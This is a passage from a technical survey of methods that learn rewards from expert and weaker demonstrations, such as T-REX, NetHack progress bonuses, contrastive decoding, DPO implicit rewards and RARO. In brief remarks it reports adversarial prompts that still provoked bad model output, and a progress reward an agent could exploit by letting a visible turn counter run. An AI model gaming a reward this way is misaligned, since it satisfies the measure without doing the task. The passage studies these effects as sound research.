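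1. Take a recorded trajectory and add a random amount of noise to it.
2. Compute the direction that each of the two diffusion models gives for the noisy trajectory, and subtract the base model's direction from the expert's.
3. Compute the direction in which the reward network's own output rises fastest.
4. Adjust the reward network to reduce the squared difference between the results of steps 2 and 3.

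After enough steps, the network's output approximates the log ratio, up to a constant that does not affect comparisons. The procedure needs no simulator or true reward, but somebody has to decide which data count as expert. Both diffusion models contain errors, so the difference between their directions may not be the gradient of any function. If it isn't, the network learns the closest fit.

The main use of this reward is to steer the base model. At each denoising step, the program adds a multiple of the reward's gradient to the base model's direction. If the reward were exact, a multiplier of 1 would turn the base model into the expert model.

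Steering is safer than maximising the same reward. Suppose a base model of weak performers ends up at positions on a line that are normally distributed around 0, and experts at positions around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log ratio of expert to base probability density is then 2x − 2. Steering adds the gradient of this reward, 2, to the base model's direction of −x, giving −(x − 2), which is the expert's direction. But an agent that only maximised 2x − 2 would go as far right as it could, well past where experts stop, because the reward keeps rising. At x = 10, for example, the reward is high because experts are far more likely to be there than the base model, even though both almost never are. If the base behaviour is instead spread evenly over all positions, the reward peaks where the experts go.

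The maze experiments, in which the task is to push a ball through a two-dimensional maze, come close to that favourable case. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trajectories with random starts and goals, then eight expert models, each for a different fixed goal. They extracted a reward from each of the 32 pairs of base and expert models, with five repetitions. After slight smoothing, the reward's highest point lay within one grid cell of the true goal in 78% of cases. In a smaller test with the data cut from 10 million steps to 10,000, the figure was still 75%.

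New agents trained from scratch on the extracted maze rewards collected 82% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward in the open maze, but only 65% as much in the medium-sized one. The average over the four mazes was 74%, while an agent that moves at random gets almost nothing, so the extracted reward contains most of the information about the goal.

The second set of experiments used simulated robots whose task was to run forward as fast as possible. The base models learned from recordings of weak performance and the expert models from recordings of expert performance, so the two had the same goal but differed in skill. Nuti and colleagues compared their reward with a discriminator of the same design, trained to tell expert from base trajectories. They also tested both on stronger, medium-level models that were not used to extract the reward. A score of 0 corresponds to random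 behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Model being steered | No steering | Discriminator | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak | 30.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Hopper, weak | 24.7 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| Walker2D, weak | 28.2 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 59.4 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.8 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| Walker2D, medium | 96.1 | 96.8 | 102.1 |

The extracted reward helped every time, but usually not by much. It closed about a seventh of the gap to 100 for the weak Walker2D model and about a fiftieth for the weak HalfCheetah model, although in theory steering should turn a weak model into the expert. On the medium HalfCheetah, the discriminator did slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error. An ideal discriminator would contain the same log ratio as the extracted reward, so the difference between the two columns reflects how well each method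 estimates the ratio, and perhaps how well each was tuned.

The user must tune how strongly to steer and when to stop. With the worst settings Nuti and colleagues report, the hopper scored 19.7, lower than with no steering. They used different settings for each robot, and a user without a true reward would have no obvious way to find good settings.

For images, the base model was Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and the "expert" was a version designed to avoid inappropriate content. Nuti and colleagues gave both models prompts written to provoke such content and extracted a reward from the difference. The reward distinguished the two models' images with over 90% accuracy, although they had not trained it as a classifier. They found that the highest-reward images in each batch were harmless and the lowest-reward ones were typically disturbing.

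The reward was tested only on judging images, and no image model was steered or trained on it. The 90% measures how often the reward identifies which model produced an image, and the base model can produce harmless images too. The safer version has the same weights as the original and differs only in its sampling procedure, which steers away from a set of unwanted prompts. The extracted reward therefore turned an existing written description of what to avoid into a score.

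### A reward from ranked demonstrations

Learning a reward from a few recordings ranked from worst to best takes much less data than training two diffusion models, which need a lot of data from each level of skill. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced a method for doing this called T-REX. Skill affects the reward network only through the order of the demonstrations, not as an input.

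The network assigns a reward r(s) to each state and does not need the demonstrators' actions. Brown and colleagues train it on pairs of short clips taken from differently ranked demonstrations. They predict which clip comes from the better demonstration using the Bradley–Terry formula that Chen, Shih and Wu used for Go, with the sum of r(s) over a clip's states as its score. If the clip from the better demonstration scores 3 and the other scores 1, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 88%, and the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. Using clips turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training pairs, but some of the labels are wrong because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch.

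T-REX is designed to outperform the best demonstrator. Suppose three recorded robots covered one, two and three metres in the same time. A policy that imitates the best one covers three metres. A reward network that has learned to rank faster robots higher can also reward speeds that no robot demonstrated, so an agent trained on it may cover six. This works only if the features that distinguished better demonstrations from worse ones still indicate better performance beyond the best demonstration.

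Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, they trained an agent with the true reward, saved it at regular intervals and recorded one run from each saved version. They then kept only the worst runs, as few as nine for some tests, and ranked them by their true returns. The new agent never received the true return, yet it often scored more than double the best demonstration. The method also worked despite considerable errors in the ranking. In another test, it worked without a ranking when the demonstrations were ordered by when a learner had produced them as it improved.

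The demonstrations in the robot tests suit the method unusually well because they all come from one program that was gradually getting better at one task, so they differ mainly in skill. Recordings of different people would also differ in style, and some of those differences could correlate with rank without causing it. Brown and colleagues kept one hand-written part of the reward, the standard penalty for using too much force at the joints. An agent trained on this penalty alone did not learn to move forward.

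A 2025 method from the games company Electronic Arts applies T-REX where the agent cannot practise at all. Game studios have large collections of recorded play by people of varying ability, but often no reward function that describes good play. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, rank some of the recordings, learn a reward from the ranking, use it to label every recorded step, and then train a policy on the labelled data. The policy maximises

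λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the policy's action, Q is that action's estimated long-term value under the learned reward, a is the recorded action, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the policy close to actions in the data, where the learned reward is most reliable.

Sestini and colleagues used 12 datasets of simulated robots, with performance ranging from mediocre to expert. On average, cloning all the data scored 49, training on the true reward scored 83 and training on the learned reward scored 85. The 85 is slightly inflated because it uses the best result for each dataset from four versions, which used rankings of different shares of the recordings. With the same share for every dataset, the learned reward averaged between 80 and 82, just below the true reward. Ranking only 5% of the recordings still gave an average of 80, so the method needs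 few rankings.

The averages combine results that varied by dataset. The learned reward was far better than cloning on most of the mixed or mediocre data. On the expert data for HalfCheetah, cloning scored 105 and the learned reward 96, so no reward was needed. On one mixed-quality dataset for Walker2D, the learned reward scored only 53, compared with 78 for the true reward, and its results varied widely between repetitions.

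Sestini and colleagues also tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which the agent has to find its way through a city. The recordings came from a program rather than from players of different ability. The learned reward scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4, but cloning scored 33.8 and giving the same reward for every step scored 33.1. Almost any method that stayed close to the recorded actions would therefore have done well, so the result is little evidence for the learned reward.

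T-REX's robot tests and TROFI both derived the ranking from the true returns. This tests whether a ranking contains enough information to replace a reward, but not whether people can supply a good ranking. The experiment that used a learner's own order of improvement is closer to the case where nobody has written a reward.

In the 2026 work described earlier, Scherer and colleagues and Pan and colleagues each trained an agent on a learned score and reported their gains in simulators. Wang and colleagues used physical robots to stack bowls and hang keys, but their labels only guided imitation. A simulated robot can fail thousands of times without consequences, which is much harder to arrange with a physical robot.

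### A measure of progress for NetHack

NetHack is a more demanding test than running forward, because a full game can take more than 30,000 actions and the in-game score is a poor guide to winning. In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) learned a reward from recordings of strong players only. They chose the ten best players on a public server by wins, giving one point for a player's first win with a type of character, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. This selection required no reward for individual moves. It resembles the win-or-loss label proposed earlier for NetHack, except that the method uses no recordings of losing players.

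Their model takes two screens from the same game and predicts how many steps apart they are. For screens at steps i and j, the target is

sign(j − i) · ln(1 + |j − i|)

The target is about 2.2 for screens eight steps apart and 6.9 for screens a thousand steps apart. The logarithm keeps long intervals, which are hard to predict, from dominating training. To predict well, the model must detect what changes as an expert's game goes on, such as the dungeon level, the character's experience and the armour quality.

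The agent then receives a bonus equal to 0.01 times the predicted number of steps between the current screen and the one from eight steps earlier. If the agent has just gone down a staircase and the change looks like 40 steps of expert play, the bonus is 0.4. This bonus helps the agent explore, but it is added to the task's ordinary reward and does not replace it. Wang and colleagues' labels for robot demonstrations, described earlier, also treat elapsed time in competent behaviour as a sign of progress.

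Bruce and colleagues tried seven tasks. In two, the agent gets frequent rewards, for points or for newly revealed parts of the dungeon. In the other five, it gets a reward only at the end, for going one or three levels down, for gaining one or three levels of experience, or for finding a character called the Oracle several levels below the start. After a billion steps of training, the bonus made little difference on the two tasks with frequent rewards. On four of the seven tasks, agents with the bonus succeeded, while the competing methods earned no reward at all. The Oracle task is hard even for people, and an intermediate player succeeded in 48% of 170 attempts.

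FORM, one of the competing methods, is similar to the skill-ratio score. Its reward is the log-probability of the next screen according to a model of expert play, minus its log-probability according to a model of the agent's own play. FORM was the strongest competing method overall, but it did poorly on the hardest tasks. Bruce and colleagues think this is because the next screen in NetHack is partly random and because ten experts with different styles are hard to predict. Nobody can know what is behind a closed door, for example, so a good move may lead to a screen to which the expert model gave a low probability. A ratio of action probabilities would avoid the game's randomness, but the recordings did not include the players' actions.

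The progress measure does not need very good demonstrators. In a simple grid world, Bruce and colleagues used a demonstrator that moved at random 97.5% of the time and took the best step otherwise. The model still learned which way the demonstrator was drifting, and an agent given the bonus found much more direct paths to the goal than the demonstrator had. More data is not always better. For the Oracle task, recordings of the top ten players worked better than those of the top 100, probably because a larger share of the top ten's data shows early play, where the Oracle is.

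The measure has several gaps:

- NetHack shows a turn counter on the screen. A model that can see it predicts elapsed time from the counter alone, and its bonus then rewards the agent for letting time pass. Bruce and colleagues had to hide the counter.
- Some good behaviour makes no visible progress. To balance a pole, for example, an agent must keep everything as it is.
- The bonus has no term for risk. The trained agents collected progress faster than the experts did, and they were noticeably more reckless.

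The recklessness matters more in a full game. An episode in these tasks ends as soon as the agent reaches its target, so there is no penalty for arriving at the Oracle almost dead. Winning the game requires surviving tens of thousands of further steps, which none of the seven tasks tests. Including weaker players' games in the training data might have helped, because the model could have learned from them which hasty descents tend to end in death.

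### Racing with experts as the only examples

Racing is less random than NetHack, but small errors hurt performance immediately. BeTAIL, Weaver and colleagues' system for Gran Turismo Sport, also uses only expert recordings. It adds a small correction to the action of a frozen sequence model and trains the correction on a discriminator's output.

After training on 49 laps by different human players on one track, the sequence model alone finished some laps on that track, slowly, and none on a second track. The recordings show experts driving on a good line at a good speed, so a car that drifts slightly wide soon reaches a state from which no expert had to recover. Practice on the track gives the model experience of such states, and the discriminator rewards it for returning to expert-like driving.

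On the first track, the correction could change the steering and throttle by at most 5% of their maximum values. This was enough for BeTAIL to finish every lap, so the sequence model was usually almost right but could not correct its own small errors. The correction had to be larger on unfamiliar tracks, up to 10% on the second and 20% on a hilly third.

Weaver and colleagues also trained drivers on a hand-written reward, which pays for progress along the centre line and subtracts a penalty for leaving the track that grows with speed. These are the results for the first track, with the rows for 17 million steps based on a single run each:

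| Driver | Steps of practice | Laps finished | Average lap time | Steering change per step (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeTAIL | 8 million | 100% | 129.2 s | 0.014 |
| Sequence model, correction trained on hand-written reward | 8 million | 94% | 135.3 s | 0.013 |
| Hand-written reward only | 8 million | 42% | 131.2 s | 0.093 |
| BeTAIL | 17 million | 100% | 125.9 s | 0.014 |
| Hand-written reward only | 17 million | 95% | 126.1 s | 0.067 |
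| Human experts | – | – | 121.5 s | 0.007 |

The two rows for corrected sequence models give the fairest comparison of rewards, since only the reward differs. The learned reward made driving faster and more reliable. The smooth steering comes from the sequence model, because both of these drivers steer smoothly and the driver trained from scratch does not. With more practice, the simple hand-written reward produced almost the same lap time as BeTAIL, but the steering was much shakier and the driver occasionally failed to finish.

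The hand-written reward in this comparison is also far from the best available. Other researchers have used more carefully tuned rewards to train agents that beat champion players at the same game, while BeTAIL remained about four seconds a lap slower than the people it learned from. The discriminator rewards the agent for resembling the experts, not for driving faster than they do. It also needs examples from each new track, though a single lap was enough for the third track.

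As one alternative, Weaver and colleagues tried a skill-conditioned model, an online version of the Decision Transformer that takes the desired return as an input. They labelled its laps with the hand-written reward and, as in earlier work, asked for twice the highest return they expected. It struggled to earn much reward even in short training runs. Weaver and colleagues suspect that chance events on the track make the return a poor instruction, the problem with luck discussed earlier. Every lap in the original data also came from an expert, so the model had few examples of what separates a high return from a low one.

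### Rewards that people follow

Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a reward learned from one person can improve the performance of other people, rather than programs. Their browser game lasts 15 seconds. Targets appear at random, disappear after a second, and count as touched when the player's cursor reaches them. The researchers told players only to collect as many points as possible and varied how many points each target was worth, but measured performance by the number of targets touched.

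Rucker and colleagues derived the points from the play of two people who had tried the ordinary version of the game. The high performer had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and the low performer 20 and 21. For each person, they used inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would explain that person's play, based on the position of a target and the speed, direction and acceleration of the cursor. The method gives a different answer each time it runs, so they kept two rewards per person. New players could tell a target's value by how much of its centre was filled in. For the control group, every target was worth one point.

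Both experiments recruited players online. The first had 1,078 usable participants, whose version of the game depended on the day they signed up. The second had 2,021 and assigned versions at random.

| Source of the points | Average targets touched, experiment 1 | Average targets touched, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High performer, reward 1 | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| High performer, reward 2 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
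| Low performer, reward 1 | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Low performer, reward 2 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Control | 31.9 | 33.1 |

In the first experiment, one of the high performer's rewards significantly improved play, as Rucker and colleagues had expected. The benefit almost disappeared in the randomised experiment, which is better evidence. The only significant improvement there came from one of the *low* performer's rewards (p = 0.034), and a standard correction for the four comparisons they made would raise that p-value to about 0.14. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a reward learned from a better player makes other people play better.

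A simulation by Rucker and colleagues may help explain the odd result. A computer player trained on the low performer's first reward touched targets much more often than the low performer had, and nearly as often as one trained on the high performer's first reward. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a goal that would make a person's behaviour the best possible. If someone sensibly goes for nearby targets but moves the mouse slowly, the method may recover the preference for nearby targets and leave out the slowness. A faster player can then do well by following that reward.

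The researchers also never compared the two performers within one model. Each reward explains one person's play, including any habits unrelated to skill, and the method does not identify which of those habits the other person shares. A skill-ratio score would cancel the shared habits, but with only one person at each level it could not separate skill from personal style. The researchers also removed negative values from the rewards and capped the highest ones to make them readable, so players were not following exactly the rewards the method had found.

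## Have such scores worked for text and code?

Language models trained on text labelled good or bad write better text when the label is set to "good". Rewards learned from expert answers have come close to rewards from an automatic checker on a simple number puzzle, but not on harder mathematics. In the work below, the labels have only two values, and the scores compare an expert with something else, such as a smaller model, an earlier version of the same model or the learner's own answers. None of the models is given a graded level of the author's ability, as the chess models are.

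One reason is that text comes without a rating, so developers have to find some other sign of quality. Sites such as Stack Exchange have plenty of reader votes, but these also depend on how many people saw the answer. Tests can show whether a program works, but they can't measure the quality of an essay. A classifier can score any text, but it is itself a learned reward and makes its own mistakes. The closest equivalent to a chess rating is the author's record, which exists for code because the contest site Codeforces rates its competitors.

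### Labels in the training text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added labels to ordinary language-model training. They split prose into sentences and code into lines, and scored each segment automatically. They put a "good" marker before every segment that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They trained the model to predict the marked text, then gave it the "good" marker when they used it to generate text. This is close to the Decision Transformer's method, with a two-valued label in place of a return.

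They tried the method on three faults: offensive language, leaked personal information and violations of a Python style guide. The models had 124 million parameters, which was small even then. The markers reduced the average probability of toxicity in the model's output from 1.41% with ordinary training to 0.11%. The same classifier supplied both the labels and this measurement, so the result shows that the model learned what the classifier counts as toxic, but would not reveal offensive text that the classifier misses. Prompts designed to provoke bad output still worked to some extent, and they became more effective over ten rounds of searching, with no clear limit.

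Labels helped most when used from the start of training. The model leaked 0.0013 items of personal information per character when labels were used throughout training, 0.0018 when they were used only in the second half, and 0.0023 when they were used only in about the last tenth.

Korbak and colleagues also tested filtering, which simply discards the bad text. It reduced the faults about as well as the markers did, and slightly better for Python style. But on two of the three tasks it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, a much larger model that they used as a rough standard of general ability. This suggests that models can learn something useful about language even from bad text. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, however, filtering matched ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts per problem, and the markers did not.

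All of these results concern the model as a policy. It could also be used to score a sentence by comparing the sentence's probability after the "good" marker with its probability after the "bad" one. By Bayes' rule, that score would mostly reproduce the output of the classifier that assigned the markers. It could add detail about which words affected the result, but it would not replace the classifier, which has to be built first.

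### Correct and incorrect programs

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used test results instead of a classifier. Its training data had hundreds of human submissions for each problem, many of them wrong. Only 27% of the C++ submissions were correct. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the developers added a few lines above each problem description to give its difficulty rating, topic tags, the programming language and whether the solution that followed was correct. When they used the model, they always asked for a correct solution.

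The rating in those lines measures the problem's difficulty, not the programmer's skill, and AlphaCode's developers set it at random between 800 and 3500 when they generated solutions. The only skill label was the correctness flag. The developers could presumably have used the competitors' own Codeforces ratings, which would have made AlphaCode much more like Maia or Allie.

The developers added their improvements one at a time to a model with about a billion parameters. The table gives the share of problems solved with ten submissions chosen from the stated number of generated programs.

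| Training | 1,000 programs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before these labels | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| With tags and difficulty | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| With correctness as well | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |

Correctness labels helped a lot when the model generated few programs and hardly at all when it generated a million. This makes sense if the label mainly makes good programs more likely, since a million attempts would find many of them anyway. The model in the last row also learned to predict whether a submission was correct, so the table does not isolate the label's effect.

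The tags and difficulty ratings seem to have helped by adding variety. In a separate test, a model of the same size solved 13.5% of problems when each program got its own random tags, 13.3% with the problem's true tags, and 11.9% when all programs for a problem shared one random set.

AlphaCode chose among its programs by running them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them, and then grouping the survivors by behaviour. It did not use its own prediction of correctness. Wrong programs can also pass tests. When the developers examined accepted programs by hand, 62% of those that passed the original tests were wrong, compared with 4% of those that passed a larger set the developers had generated.

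### What later work did with labels

Recent work has mostly labelled texts by source rather than quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, then removed the addresses near the end of training so that the model would also work without them. Training was up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to the prompt also improved results on some tasks and reduced harmful output, which suggests that the model had learned some connection between source and quality. Each experiment was run only once, and the paper does not explain the mechanism.

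*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a drawback to training with labels, using artificial languages whose rules the researchers knew. Given a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse at inferring what kind of text it was. They caught up when the prompt was long, and then did better on the task itself. A model that always receives a label in training is apparently trained less to infer it from the text. If the same is true of skill labels, a skill-conditioned model might estimate an unknown author's level poorly from a short sample.

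The technique is now used in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes labels for content type, language, domain and source, none of which is a grade. A source label may carry some information about quality, but these papers measured training speed and task performance, not whether the model could tell good work from bad.

### A large model against a small one

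Contrastive decoding needs no labels at all. Li and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) as a way to choose the next word when a language model writes. It compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one:

score(word) = log p_expert(word | text so far) − log p_amateur(word | text so far)

This has the same form as the skill-ratio score, and the program picks the highest-scoring word among those that pass the cut-off described earlier. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the two models give these invented probabilities:

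| Next word | Large model | Small model | Difference of the logs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −1.46 |
| not | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | −1.83 |

The difference penalises "Sydney", the obvious guess. But it ranks "not" above "Canberra", and a cut-off at a tenth of the top probability, here 0.06, lets "not" through. A later form of the method, set out in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), multiplies the expert's score by 1 + β and subtracts β times the amateur's. In terms of log-probabilities, this amounts to

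log p_expert + β·(log p_expert − log p_amateur)

which combines the two scores that could grade a chess move: the log-probability at high skill and the skill ratio. With β at 0.5, as in the last column, "Canberra" wins clearly.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), contrastive decoding reduces repetition and generic phrasing and improves factual accuracy without further training. However, it requires running two models, and the results are sensitive to the choice of amateur. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the large model's family as the amateur, for example pairing a 125-million-parameter amateur with a 13-billion-parameter model. An extremely simple amateur made the text worse because it made so many errors that they no longer indicated which ones the large model was prone to. Hiding most of the preceding text from the amateur made its writing less coherent,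 so the comparison favoured coherence. The developer therefore decides which fault to penalise by choosing how to weaken the amateur, which is much like writing part of a reward function.

The word "amateur" is also misleading, because it suggests that the small model resembles a human novice. Both models learn to predict everybody's writing, good and bad, and the large one is better at it. If a beginner's program contains a typical beginner's bug, the large model may well predict the bug better than the small one, and the score would then favour the bug. The score compares how well the two models predict, whereas a chess model with a rating input compares the skill of the players it predicts. Weakened versions of Stockfish failed to predict weak chess players for a similar reason.

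### The reward inside a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. It starts with a reference model π_ref, usually one that already follows instructions, and produces a new model π. The method assumes that π maximises an unknown reward minus a penalty for departing from π_ref. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *From Novice to Expert*, give the formula for the reward that follows:

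r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The rest is called the *implicit reward* because nobody trains a separate network to produce it. The coherent reward computed from a cloned policy uses the same algebra.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of one answer by 4 and lowered that of another by 6. Their implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 73% probability that a person would prefer the first answer.

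The implicit reward compares the same model before and after training on preferences. It resembles the reward that Jacq and colleagues recovered by watching an agent improve, but here the reference model is already competent, so the difference contains only what the preference data changed. Abilities that both models share don't affect the score, and a writing style the judges liked raises it as much as a real improvement would.

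This reward also seems less reliable on unfamiliar data. The usual alternative is an *explicit* reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that implicit rewards generalise poorly to data unlike the training data, while explicit reward models do better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) connects the quality of the implicit reward to how well the underlying model generates text. That explanation may be incomplete. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that known differences between the two training methods might explain why the resulting language models differ, but not why the two kinds of reward differ in accuracy. A skill-ratio score also comes from a model's word or move probabilities, so it may have the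 same weakness.

### Selected examples as a hidden reward

Fine-tuning on good examples involves more than imitation, because somebody has to choose the examples. Qin and Springenberg (2025) titled their paper *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and can be improved)*. A short calculation shows how this claim can be true.

Suppose a policy π_ref writes answers, and a curator keeps the good ones (R = 1) and throws away the rest (R = 0). We then train a new policy π on the answers that are left. Its success rate is

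E_π[R] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·R] ≥ E_ref[R] + E_ref[R·log(π/π_ref)]

The inequality holds because x is at least 1 + log x for any positive x. Only the last term depends on the new policy, and fine-tuning on the kept answers maximises that term. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, while reinforcement learning optimises the success rate directly.

In the earlier example of two actions that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, fine-tuning on the successes produces the same policy as Russo's success conditioning. The bound guarantees that this policy succeeds at least 63.4% of the time, and its true rate is 66.7%. The bound becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the old one, which leaves room for improvement. The reward here is the curator's decision to keep or discard, whether or not anyone wrote it as a formula.

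### An expert's step against the learner's

Deng and colleagues' method, StepAgent, learns from both the expert's and the learner's actions, whereas plain fine-tuning on expert records uses only the expert's. It stops an expert's record before each action, lets the learner choose an action in the same situation, and treats the expert's choice as the better one. One version trains on these pairs with DPO, and the other uses a discriminator's output as the reward, as in adversarial imitation. Both versions distinguish only between expert and learner, with no skill levels in between.

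They tested it on seven tasks, including online shopping, simulated housework and questions that require several searches. The figures here are averages of the seven scores, each out of 100, for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert records | 49.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the task's final result | 49.8 |
| ETO, which compares whole attempts | 53.2 |
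| StepAgent with DPO | 55.1 |
| StepAgent with a discriminator | 55.4 |
| StepAgent with a discriminator and the final result | 55.9 |

Reinforcement learning on the task's own result may have been a weak baseline, because it barely improved on fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues also report a version of StepAgent that uses only the final result. Its scores are identical to ETO's on all seven tasks, so it is probably not a separate run of the same algorithm. StepAgent's advantage over ETO is small on individual tasks. On simulated housework it is 2.7 points, or about four of the 134 test tasks.

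For the three question-answering tasks, GPT-4 supplied the expert demonstrations, and Deng and colleagues kept only those that ended with exactly the right answer. Selecting the demonstrations therefore relied on an automatic check, although the training that followed did not need one. The method also treats every step that differs from the expert's as worse, even if it would have worked just as well. Performance on the shopping task began to fall after three rounds with DPO and after seven with the discriminator. Deng and colleagues suspect that the learner's steps had become too similar to the expert's to provide a useful contrast.

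### Learning to reason from expert answers

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them with a checker that rewards correct final answers, so the training only works on problems whose answers a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, which replaces the checker with a critic. The critic receives two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the learner, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward for being right, and the learner earns one for fooling it. One language model plays both roles and reasons in both.

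The tests used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models not trained to reason. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem beat an expert's.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry wins (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
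| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer likely | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

RARO achieved 94% of the checker's improvement on Countdown and 55% to 60% on DeepMath, depending on model size. It can therefore substitute for a checker where none exists, but a checker is still clearly better for mathematics. RARO also had some help from a checker on the two mathematical tasks, where the checker scored the validation answers that Cai and colleagues used to choose the best version of each model.

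The method in the third row of the table is related to the log-probability score. The learner writes its reasoning and then receives a reward based on the probability its own network assigns to the expert's answer. This worked moderately well on DeepMath but had almost no effect on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suggest that the original model's probabilities were too uninformative on Countdown. A critic trained for the purpose provided a much better signal than the model's existing probabilities.

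The poetry result is the most relevant to tasks that have no correct answer, and also the hardest to interpret. A single language model judged the poems, and at a win rate of 25%, the expert's poem still usually won. But a model fine-tuned on the same poems won only 5.9% of the time, so the contrast between expert and learner provided useful information that imitation did not.

The critic was also useful for choosing among finished answers. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The tournament compared pairs of the model's own answers, although every pair in the critic's training had included an expert's answer.

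### Style or quality

A critic trained only to tell expert text from the learner's can succeed by detecting style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by including text from both the expert and the learner in the "good" and "bad" training examples. The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any learner reasoning that reaches the same final answer. The bad examples are the learner's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted. The critic, a classifier D, learns to separate the two groups, and the reward for each word is log D − log(1 − D), the log-odds that the reasoning so far belongs to the good group.

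The method checks final answers against an answer key, so it still relies on a success flag, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as learning without an external checker. In this form, it would not work for poetry.

In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the best version of the reward did better than fine-tuning on the expert's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 85.8% with the reward and 70.1% after fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad scientific knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse with the reward, scoring 43.3% compared with 47.2% after fine-tuning.

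The score depended heavily on how often the classifier graded the reasoning. It was 85.8% with a single grade at the end, 78.8% with a grade every 15 words or word fragments, and 38.4% with a grade at every word. A single final grade was best in seven of the nine combinations. The finer grades were meant for finding the step where an argument first goes wrong, and the learned reward did this with up to 86.1% accuracy. A skill-ratio score also grades every word or move, so judging individual steps well would not be enough to show that it can train another model.

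## Can the model do better than the people it imitates?

Researchers have shown that a model trained to imitate people can outplay them by leaving out the mistakes that individual players make. If it could not, one might also expect it to judge stronger players poorly. A user can also ask the model for a skill level above any in its training data, but there seems to be no published test in which a chess model reached that level.

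### Why a faithful copy can't beat the best player

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends its demonstrators when it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They first prove that a perfect imitator can't do this if it samples each action in proportion to its probability.

Suppose k people supply the training data, and each of them is equally likely to be the one who acts in any given situation. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of their probabilities:

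p(a|s) = (1/k) · Σ π_i(a|s)

The expected reward is the sum of each action's reward times its probability. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the k people's expected rewards, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If one player finds the best move 60% of the time and another finds it 30%, the model finds it 45% of the time.

The proof treats each decision separately, so it applies only loosely to a whole chess game, where one player's plan may not suit another player's next move. Adding a rating input only changes whose behaviour the model averages, so the limit remains.

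### A vote among the demonstrators

The limit disappears if the program favours the more probable moves. Programs usually do this with a setting called the temperature, τ, which replaces each probability p(a) with

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves b. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and as it approaches 0 the program always plays the most probable move. This amounts to a vote, because the most probable move is the one that most demonstrators would have chosen.

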